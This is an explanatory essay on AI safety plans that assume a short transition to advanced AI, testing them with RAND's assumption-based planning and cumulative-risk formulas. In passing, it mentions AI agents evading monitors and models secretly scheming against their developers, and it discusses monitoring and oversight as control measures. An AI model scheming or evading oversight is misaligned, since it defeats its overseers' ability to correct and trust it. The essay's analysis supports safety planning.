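# AI safety plans that assume a short transition, and how to test them

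## What the transition to advanced AI is, and which parts of it plans assume to be short

The transition to advanced AI is the period between the first AI systems that change who or what holds power and a stable arrangement in which the main risks from AI are low. People who work on AI safety (keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) and AI governance (the laws, agreements and institutions around those systems) write plans for getting through it. The worst outcomes they plan against are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Many of the plans work if some part of the transition lasts months or a few years, but may fail if it lasts decades.

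Much of the literature describes the transition as a change in what machines can do. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, might quickly build better versions of itself. The result would be an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. The capability transition is the move from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human expert. It is only part of the transition period, because a world that has just acquired superintelligence may still be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues warn that such machines might make cheap doomsday devices possible, and that countries might cut protections to stay competitive.

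### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI capability is advancing very fast, and AI now speeds up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take to do the same work. On METR's original plot, task length doubled every four months. METR's November update added far longer tasks and showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

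METR also spent months inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that capabilities there are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check only some of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

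Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of capability progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Capability depends on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and on better algorithms. If algorithms alone produce the speed-up, they must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown about 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to around 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

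AI models' judgment lags behind their other abilities. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in the same way. If this weakness persists, it could slow the last stretch of the capability transition, though the pace has doubled despite it.

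### Capability, adoption and rivalry

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares the approach to human-level AI to hiking up into a cloud, where nobody can name the step at which they entered it. For planning, he looks instead for civilisation-scale changes. The examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

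These could happen in different decades. An AI system might be able to take over while running in a single data centre, whereas unemployment on that scale requires millions of employers to buy the technology and reorganise around it. The first depends on capability, while the second depends on adoption, also called diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into use across people, firms and countries. A model that can do a bookkeeper's job changes little at a firm whose records are on paper, or in a country where the law requires a human signature. Adoption can therefore trail capability by years even if AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did.

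Rivalry between developers and between states is a third part of the transition, with its own duration. It can end early, through an agreement or one side's victory, or continue long after every serious competitor has superhuman systems. Bostrom and colleagues explain that developers in a race spend less on safety research, tolerate fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that make their systems slower or weaker. The competitors also change. In Ord's sketch of 2035, different companies lead, perhaps after a financial bubble has burst, and China may have moved ahead in chips because American export controls gave it thirteen years of incentive to build its own industry.

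The processes affect one another. Rivalry pushes developers to build faster, and income from adoption funds their work. Very capable AI might also shorten adoption by designing the robots, rewriting the software and training the staff, and Bostrom and colleagues expect economic growth to rise, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. A forecast that the whole transition will be brief depends on something like this being true. Otherwise, the capability transition could take eighteen months while adoption takes fifteen years and the contest between states continues throughout.

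### Arriving soon is different from being over soon

In AI safety, "timelines" refers to how long it will be until some form of advanced AI exists. The estimates span wide ranges. Forethought reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a prominent advocate of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an interval from 3 years to 100. These forecasts are about when the transition will start, so someone who is certain that it will begin in 2028 could still expect it to end in either 2030 or 2058.

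Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the two questions on a grid, with short or long timelines on one axis and slow or fast takeoff on the other. "Takeoff" is the climb from the first human-level AI to much more powerful successors, so it corresponds to the capability transition. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument for this view (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across the board). Companies can coordinate more easily while only a handful of them can build frontier systems. Starting early also leaves less of a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could turn one new idea into a sudden jump in capability. And a month during takeoff is more useful than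 a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems, regulators can respond to systems they have seen, and the public has time to adapt.

This plan assumes AI arrives soon, but it only works if the next stage is drawn out. One commenter on the essay objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can hurry the start without being able to slow what follows. That objection looks stronger after METR's findings at Anthropic.

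*AI 2027* combines an early start with a fast takeoff, in which a company recklessly sets off self-improving AI. A late start could also lead to a fast takeoff, since superintelligence could be decades away and then emerge within days. In older surveys, AI researchers allowed for a late start and a slow takeoff. Bostrom and colleagues cite a 75% likelihood that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years, which leaves a 25% likelihood that it would not. Present evidence points to a much faster capability transition, but thirty years is still a useful stress test for the whole transition period, alongside cases of three and ten years.

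### Three periods that plans expect to be brief

The first is a lead, which is the time a rival would need to match the capability of the leading developer or country. Suppose a company believes it is nine months ahead of its nearest competitor and plans to stop building stronger models for six months to work on safety. The plan works only if the company is right about its lead, the competitor does not catch up faster than expected, and six months of research is enough.

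Some leads are meant to provide more than research time. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the option of favouring development paths that give some actor a decisive advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world if coordination were about to fail catastrophically. The lead would then have to last long enough for both the research and the stabilising.

Partial deployment means that a technology or safeguard covers some actors and not others. Suppose large banks and power companies use AI to repair their software before attackers get equally good tools, but small hospitals and poorer countries have to wait. Attackers can keep attacking the unprotected group for as long as this gap lasts, and plans that assume a short transition treat it as a brief inconvenience.

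During the same period, a careful developer may withhold a dangerous model while others, who could use it for attacks, reach the same capability on their own or through leaked information. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses this possibility to argue for releasing systems earlier, because holding them back can make the eventual jump in deployed capability larger.

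Another part of the transition is coexistence, in which people and highly capable AI systems both hold real influence. Suppose a government lets AI agents draft its budgets and manage its purchasing while officials keep the power to overrule them. After a year the officials still know how to do the work themselves, but after twenty years most of the officials who knew how have retired.

These periods can overlap, and one may end while the others continue. A company can lose its lead within a year while partial deployment lasts a decade. Officials can still be sharing power with AI systems long after every country has good defences. A plan that relies on more than one of these periods being short therefore needs a separate reason to expect each to be short.

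### State risk and step risk

Whether a longer transition is more dangerous depends on the kind of risk. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. The distinction appears to originate with Bostrom, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A state risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Another of Bostrom's examples is a soldier with his head above a parapet, who gives an enemy sniper more opportunities the longer he stays up.

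A step risk comes from making a change, and depends little on how long the change takes. For example, crossing a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) and *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) use the term "transition risk" for this. "Step risk" is clearer here, because the transition period contains risks of both kinds.

The distinction between state risks and step risks changes what planners should do. Sandberg applied the survival curves that demographers use for individuals to the human species. Too little was known to build a sensible mortality table, but the exercise still showed that state risks should be reduced as early as possible. With a step risk, preparation matters more than haste. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to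 be low relative to the step risk from AI itself. On that view, delaying advanced AI by a decade adds little state risk and gives people more time to prepare.

AI is usually classed as a step risk, and the EA Forum entry calls it perhaps the clearest example. Bostrom wrote that the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk *given a fast takeoff*, in which case it hardly matters whether the process takes twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. The entry leaves out that condition. If the transition takes ten years, a good part of the danger depends on how long it lasts. Each year, thieves have another chance to steal a powerful model, rival states may misread each other in another crisis, and a misbehaving AI agent has another chance to evade its monitors. Even small yearly risks add up. Bostrom's judgment that waiting does little harm applied to a world without such systems, not to years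 spent living with them.

Some of the risk is step risk, however long the transition lasts. The first time people give an AI system control that they cannot take back, the risk depends mainly on how well they have prepared. Extra years can reduce that risk but also add state risk, so a long transition may be safer than a short one if the world is reasonably stable in the meantime.

### Why plans leave the length out

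Authors often don't say how long the transition will last because their plans end at an event. One common endpoint is the handover, when people let AI systems take over safety research or important decisions without checking them in detail. Another is superintelligence. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* includes a typical version, in which a test reveals dangerous capabilities, the leading developers slow down, and the extra time is enough either to arrange a longer slowdown or to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) well enough to deploy AGI. The plan doesn't specify how much time would be enough, and it has no next step if alignment takes six years and the slowdown lasts one.

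Expectations about superintelligence make it seem natural for plans to stop when it arrives. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, and that if it led to a single world-level decision-maker, many global coordination problems would disappear too. Someone who expects this has little reason to ask who will renew the safeguards years later. Ord advises that most plans should produce results before transformative AI arrives, because later ones are likely to be badly disrupted. This is sensible advice for choosing a project, but if everyone followed it, there would be very little planning for the years afterward.

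In Ord's broader account, humanity is in a much longer transition that other writers call a time of perils, a limited period of high existential risk followed by lasting low risk. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord dated its start to the atomic bomb and spoke of surviving "the next few centuries". Lasting safety, or "existential security", comes only when humanity has both avoided the current risks and built mechanisms that keep it safe. Superintelligence might help with this, but its arrival would not show that those mechanisms had been built.

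Plans tied to milestones can also depend on an unstated duration. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on measured capability, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set level. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the effort on behalf of Anthropic and writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The rule sets no date, but if the science of monitoring needs eight years to reach the next level, every developer able to cross the limit has to hold back for that long, including companies founded after the others agreed to it.

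## Finding the assumption in a written plan

Plans that end at an event or a milestone seldom give a number of years, so a reader has to infer the assumed duration from the proposed actions. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for finding a plan's assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends into a most likely future, which works badly when no single future is very likely. The method, described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), starts instead with an existing plan and identifies the assumptions that could make it fail if they turned out to be wrong.

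### RAND's five steps

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions, meaning any assertions about the future that underlie it, written or not. The unwritten ones are the hardest to find and often the most valuable, and Dewar and colleagues look for them in the plan's choices. For example, an army that puts offence ahead of defence is assuming something about its future wars, and the reader can ask what. A promise to train excellent soldiers is less informative, because any army would make it. Omissions can also reveal assumptions. If a plan depends on long-range weapons and doesn't say what to do if they fail, it assumes that they will work.

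The second step is to pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. (The 1993 report called these assumptions "important". Dewar's 2002 book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, introduced the clearer term.) An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it before the planning horizon, which is the furthest date the planners consider. The horizon matters because any assumption could fail given unlimited time. In Dewar's example of a dinner for two, the guest's availability is load-bearing on any evening, but it is far more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.

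In the remaining steps, planners define signposts, which are events or measurements showing that an assumption is starting to fail. They also take shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare in case it fails. A company that relies on a nine-month lead might track how quickly rivals match each new model (a signpost), protect its research from theft (shaping), and negotiate terms for a joint slowdown in case the lead disappears (hedging).

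RAND's team found 23 assumptions in one draft Army doctrine, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Among the examples they published, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing. Dewar recalls a hidden assumption from 1987 that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. Once the assumption was explicit, the doctrine's drafters changed the text to address that lead directly. Most of the evidence for the method consists of examples like this. Dewar and colleagues concede that following a single plan over time can't prove the method works, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful.

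### Four questions for an AI plan

To find an assumption about duration, a reader can turn RAND's first two steps into four questions:

1. What event starts the period?
2. What event ends it?
3. What keeps things safe in between?
4. What wears that protection out?

The two events mark the start and end of the period the plan has to cover. The protection and whatever wears it out determine how long the protection lasts before someone must renew or replace it. The plan works if the period ends before the protection does, or if somebody can renew the protection in time.

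Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding security holes, and offers it only to approved customers until defenders have repaired their systems. The period starts when the model gains this ability and ends when the repairs are finished. Restricting access stops protecting defenders once another developer releases an equally capable model to everyone. If that happens eight months into the period and small hospitals need six years to finish their repairs, the plan leaves them exposed for more than five years, which a reader couldn't tell from the word "until".

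Other common expressions hide durations in much the same way:

| Wording | What to ask |
|---|---|
| "interim", "temporary" | What replaces this measure, and how long will the replacement take to build? |
| "bridge" | What is on the far side, and does it exist yet? |
| "until" | Does anything in the plan bring that event about? What if it comes ten years late? |
| "buy time" | How much time, and how long does the work that fills it take? |
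| "for the foreseeable future" | How many years ahead can the authors foresee? |
| "gradually", "as institutions adapt" | What is the least time this needs, and what if there is less? |

The last row identifies plans that depend on a long transition. The same questions are worth asking about these plans, because a plan to train a new profession of AI inspectors, for example, can fail simply by running out of time.

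### DeepMind's approach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper describes its approach as a research agenda, but RAND's method works best on plans that are close to being carried out. RAND's team learned little when they tried the method on a ranked list of everything the Army would buy if money were no object, because nobody had yet made a hard choice. The DeepMind paper does make a hard choice, by concentrating on safety measures that developers could quickly add to current systems (an "anytime" approach) and leaving out research that might take many years to produce results.

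They explain that choice with five assumptions:

- Developers will keep building frontier AI in broadly the current way.
- AI capability won't stop at the human level.
- The arrival date of very capable AI is uncertain, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI may accelerate its own development.
- Capability won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it, which the authors call approximate continuity.

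The last three assumptions concern pace. Continuity only links capability to inputs, but it is the easiest of the three to misread, because it sounds like an assurance that progress will be slow. If AI systems doing research multiply the research effort, capability can rise very quickly without any jump relative to inputs. In the discussion of *On Google's Safety Plan*, a critic granted that the assumption was reasonable but thought it too uncertain to support a safety argument. Someone replying on the paper's behalf pointed out that continuous progress "can still be very fast".

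None of the five gives the length of the dangerous period. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, and they describe this "period of transition" as one of "elevated risk", but they don't estimate how long it will last. The closest figure is in the paper's evidence for acceleration, where a 2023 model by Tom Davidson gives a median of three years between AI that could automate 20% of human cognitive labour and AI that could automate nearly all of it. This figure covers only the capability transition, and the risk could stay high long afterwards.

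The four questions help to locate the gap. The period starts as AI takes over research work, and METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest that this is already happening there. The paper describes no event that ends the period. The closest candidate is what the paper calls bootstrapping, in which each aligned AI system helps to align its successor, but this process has no last step, and the paper leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future research.

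In the meantime, developers keep people safe by securing their models against theft, restricting access to dangerous capabilities and monitoring what the models do. They also use amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge another AI system's work. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these protections could stop working. Oversight might work on systems moderately more capable than the overseer but fail with superintelligence. Access restrictions do little unless every frontier developer has them, because an attacker can switch to a less careful company's model. They could also fail if dangerous capabilities start to come from combinations of parts that anyone can reproduce.

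Tying safeguards to capability is a sensible defence against a fast capability transition, because the safeguards are due whenever the capability appears. But rivals and thieves keep working even if DeepMind's own models stop improving, so a restriction on a capability that only two companies have in 2027 may offer little protection by 2032. The plan therefore depends on how long restrictions must hold across all developers. The paper doesn't state that duration, and it leaves the governance needed to maintain the restrictions out of its scope.

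A transition can also be too short for this approach. Shah and colleagues put off work on some risks because they expect to see them coming, "giving us time to develop mitigations". This depends on safety research speeding up alongside capability research. They expect the two to accelerate at roughly similar rates because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. METR's finding that models are still poor at designing evaluations gives some reason to doubt this. If AI remains better at improving models than at working out how to test them, there could be very little time to develop mitigations.

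### Many conditions at once

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* rates Google's plan the best of any frontier company's, but argues that the plan depends on too many things going right together. The essay lists eight. Progress must be fairly predictable, and there must be enough time to find mitigations once stronger capabilities appear. Somebody has to know which capability level is dangerous, and tests have to show when AI reaches it. The AI that helps with alignment must be aligned, or its misalignment must be easy to spot, or its alignment must be unnecessary. Google must keep giving enough computing power to safety even when it could make more money using that power elsewhere. AI good enough to solve alignment must not itself be an existential threat, and alignment must be solvable without superintelligence.

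If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 43%. At 95% each, it is 66%. But the essay's claim that one failure makes the whole plan fail is too strong. DeepMind's approach includes a second line of defence in case a model turns out to be misaligned, as the essay acknowledges. The conditions also aren't independent, since a company that can reliably spot dangerous capabilities probably has a better chance of spotting misalignment.

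RAND deliberately avoids testing combinations of failed assumptions. Eight vulnerable assumptions can fail in 255 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues would rather examine eight single failures well than get lost in the rest. They allow an exception where a particular combination clearly matters. The length of the transition is a good candidate, because changing it tests several of the eight conditions together. If the transition lasts much longer than expected, rivals have longer to catch up and Google faces many more annual budgets in which to move computing power from safety to products, but researchers also have more time to find mitigations. The essay also suggests that governments require companies to have different plans for different takeoff speeds, which would make companies do some of this testing themselves.

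### A plan with its horizon on the first page

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is more explicit about time. *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027, will carry out whatever plan it receives, and will accept a delay of at most three months. At a minimum, the company must keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) safe from theft. It must also ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly isn't successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers). Hobbhahn also assumes that nobody will stop racing and that researchers will make no major breakthrough in alignment techniques.

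Once readers know the timeline a plan assumes, they can see which recommendations depend on it. Hobbhahn gives low priority to fundamental research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because relying on it is too risky with only two or three years to go. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 can accept the rest of the reasoning and give that research high priority. Hobbhahn also warns that some security measures take a few years to develop, so a company that waits until it needs them will be too late.

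The plan is less explicit about what follows AGI. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, the first such system does a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the company uses the results to align the next system. Everything after 2027 depends on that speedup. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* observed that the company could reach Hobbhahn's goal and still face a catastrophe, depending on "what happens afterwards". Another reader noticed that the plan assumes governments won't react in time. Dewar recommends showing a list of assumptions to outsiders because they will often add something that the planners thought too obvious to write down.

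### Running a plan at 3, 10 and 30 years

The four questions show where a plan assumes a duration. To test how much the plan depends on that duration, the reader can leave the plan unchanged and suppose that the transition lasts 3, 10 or 30 years. For each case, the reader asks whether the protection would still be working, who would have to renew it, and what would break first. AI capability advances quickly in all three. In the 30-year case, AI passes the best human experts early, but adoption, rivalry or coexistence keeps the transition going for decades.

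If the 3-year case starts at the end of 2026, it leaves until the end of 2029 to do the research and reach a stable arrangement. DeepMind's preference for measures that developers can apply immediately seems right in this case, and the main worry is whether safety research can keep up.

Over ten years, the plan would have to work until 2036. Shah and colleagues examined the evidence for their assumption about how developers will build AI, but only up to 2030, and they write that a shift to a different method would force them to fundamentally reconsider their approach. Restrictions that depend on a few companies controlling the most capable models could also fail during those ten years.

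In the 30-year case, slow research that the paper leaves out, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, would have had time to produce results. The dangers it sets aside, including a gradual loss of human influence with no single AI system at fault, would also have had time to develop. To help experts imagine the distant future, RAND's team asked them to suppose that they had slept for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. The experts could then ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world to work out what the Army now did. For an AI plan, the questions might include whether the company that wrote it still exists and whether any official can still do the work without AI.

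People can learn from the three cases without agreeing on how likely each one is, and three are few enough to work through by hand. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a related computerised test that runs models hundreds to thousands of times to see how a plan performs across many plausible futures.

Even an assumption that looks safe for decades can affect what planners should do now. Dewar and colleagues compare the time before an assumption could fail with the time needed to prepare for its failure. If an assumption looks safe for 25 years and preparation takes 8, planners can wait 17 years. If it looks safe for 20 years and preparation takes 20, they have to start today.

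## Calculating how much risk a longer transition adds

Testing a plan against transitions of 3, 10 and 30 years shows which parts might fail. To compare the three cases, planners also need to know how much risk the extra years add.

Let h be the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − h. Getting through T years means getting through each one in turn, so the chance of lasting the whole period is (1 − h)^T, and the cumulative risk is

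1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 1%, the cumulative risk is about 3% after 3 years, 10% after 10 and 26% after 30. The last figure is below 30% because a year's risk only counts if humanity has survived the years before it. The same formula gives the chance that a treaty breaks down, if h is the treaty's yearly chance of collapse.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may run, for example at 1% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that a steady 1% a month compounds to about 11% over one year, 30% over three years and 70% over ten. A company could therefore obey the cap every month and still be very dangerous, unless the period is short or its actual risk soon falls far below the cap.

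### Rising and falling yearly risk

The yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant for decades. It could fall as monitoring improves and states learn to handle AI crises, or rise as more groups get powerful systems and safeguards weaken. The table compares four possibilities.

| Yearly risk | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 100% |
| Constant 2% | 6% | 18% | 45% | 100% |
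| Starts at 2%, halves every ten years | 5% | 13% | 22% | 25% |
| Starts at 1%, doubles every ten years | 3% | 13% | 64% | 100% |

If the risk starts at 2% a year and halves every ten years, each decade adds half as much risk as the one before, so all the later decades together add only as much as the first. The total never goes above about 25%, however long the transition lasts. At a constant 2% a year, the total reaches 45% in thirty years and keeps rising. Over thirty years, the falling risk also adds up to slightly less than a constant 1% a year, even though it starts twice as high.

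A plan that assumes a short transition can therefore still work in a long one if it also makes the yearly risk fall. The fourth case is the most worrying, and it would be hard to recognise early because its total risk after three years is almost the same as at a constant 1%.

Nobody has measured h for advanced AI, and uncertainty about it changes the total risk. Suppose a planner thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is 1%, but the risk over thirty years is 23%, rather than the 26% that a known yearly risk of 1% would give, because all the danger is in one of the two cases. Each year without a catastrophe is also slight evidence that the yearly risk is zero.

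### When waiting makes a step safer

So far the formula covers only state risk. To include step risk, let s be the chance that a dangerous step, such as giving an AI system permanent control, goes wrong. The total risk of waiting T years and then taking the step is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − h)^T

Waiting reduces s only if people use the extra time to make the step safer. Gan explains that slowing AI development spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. During a pause there is no step risk, but the models already in use remain dangerous.

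Suppose the step would have a 20% chance of failure today, and research lowers that chance by a tenth each year. If the world also faces a state risk of 0.5% a year, the total risk is 20% with no wait, 16% after three years, 12% after ten and 15% after thirty. The total is lowest after a wait of about fourteen years. If the state risk is 2% a year, the total is lowest after about two years, and waiting thirty raises it to 46%.

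*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this kind of trade-off to analyze when to deploy superintelligence. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces step risk by more than it adds in state risk. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more.

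In Gan's main scenario, the risk can depend heavily on how productive safety research is. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. The starting figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the developer first spends up to a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path, the risk can fall to 8%. But this requires safety research to be productive enough, and nobody knows how much a month of it reduces the risk. Meeting a risk limit close to 1% a month takes at least 17 months of all-out safety research at the assumed productivity. If research is half as productive, it takes at least 34 months, more than the 30 allowed for development and delay together.

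### The time of perils debate

The value of reducing risk now also depends on whether risk will fall after the transition. Many writers call reducing risk astronomically valuable because humanity's future could be so long. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that high present risk weakens their case unless risk falls to a very low level fairly soon and stays there.

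Thorstad starts with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which assumes that each century of human existence is worth v, that each has the same risk r of extinction, and that extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries, and if it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

In this model, cutting the present century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the initial risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, the same fractional cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter because another catastrophe will probably follow.

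A time of perils changes the result. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level. Cutting this century's risk by f is now worth roughly

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (value of the safe future)

The first two terms give the probability of the catastrophe that the action prevents. The third is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth when r is 20%, measured in centuries like the present one:

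| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Even a thirty-year transition fits within Thorstad's first century, so "short" means something different here than in an AI plan. At a yearly risk of 1%, humanity has a 97% chance of surviving three years and a 74% chance of surviving thirty, so the longer transition makes the safe future about a quarter less likely. Raising the later risk from 0.01% to 1% a century makes the safe future about a hundred times less valuable. Thorstad's argument therefore depends more on how much risk an AI plan leaves behind than on whether the plan takes three years or thirty. A lasting risk of 0.1% a year amounts to nearly 10% a century, even though the yearly figure may sound like success.

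Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a large fall. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people started acting for all of humanity, the stakes it considers would grow only twentyfold. Settling other planets would help with asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a misaligned superintelligence.

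Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage the risks. Many AI plans depend on this outcome, so the paper gives their proponents a reason to defend that assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gave another reason in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early argument that wealth brings safety. Shulman thought that very low risk and high consumption could clearly coexist once people had solved the underlying problems and understood the trade-offs. Until then, more wealth might not help, because fear of being conquered can drive rich and poor countries alike to build dangerous technology. On this view, risk could fall a long way without people becoming much wiser or more patient, but only if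 rivalry ended, and rivalry could outlast the capability transition by decades.

Another reply to Thorstad is that many of the largest risks are step risks. Nuclear arsenals are dangerous for as long as they exist, so it is natural to describe them with a constant risk per century. But if most of the danger from AI comes from handing over control for the first time, humanity faces that danger once, so risk can be very high this century and very low afterwards.

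The step-risk reply is weaker if there are many dangerous steps. Thorstad observes that future technology will probably far outstrip our own, so the reasons for thinking risk is high now are also reasons to expect even higher risk later. A successful handover in 2030 might be followed by a dozen others, each to a system that people understand less well. A plan that relies on this reply needs a reason to expect few dangerous steps, or something that makes the later ones safer.

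### Whether faster growth is safer

Thorstad considers economic growth the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the original version, attributed risk to consumption when the worst risks come from technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents a new model in which the danger comes from technology.

In the simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Multiplying the yearly risk at each level of technology by the years spent there, then adding up the results, gives a total that determines the chance of catastrophe. Suppose society must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.5% a year. Spending forty years there gives an 18% chance of catastrophe, and moving through it twice as fast cuts that to about 10%. Staying there forever makes catastrophe certain. Faster growth may raise the yearly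 risk for a while, because dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but society also leaves the dangerous stage sooner.

This helps only if some later stage is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government to their model, which can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the government spends a growing share on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the yearly risk rises at first and later declines towards zero. They call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

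In their illustration, the present risk is 0.1% a year and starts to fall after about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ahead ten years in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it skips just ten years of low risk. A similar jump would be worth much more if the yearly risk were 2%.

The result depends on everything that affects risk speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with calendar time, however fast technology advances. Faster technological growth can then turn a future with some chance of survival into one with none. This is a serious problem when applying the model to AI in 2026, because AI is speeding up AI research in particular, while treaty negotiations and the training of inspectors still take about as long as before. The Kuznets curve also depends on governments spending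 the right amount on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work in which Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that actual policy is far from that.

The conclusion changes again if the danger comes from developing new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat development as a series of risky experiments. If two experiments are equally dangerous whether researchers run them together or one after the other, speed doesn't change the total risk. If running them together is more dangerous, perhaps because the same few people have to watch both, faster growth adds risk. In one version, where risk per year rises with the square of the pace, moving twice as fast doubles the cumulative hazard.

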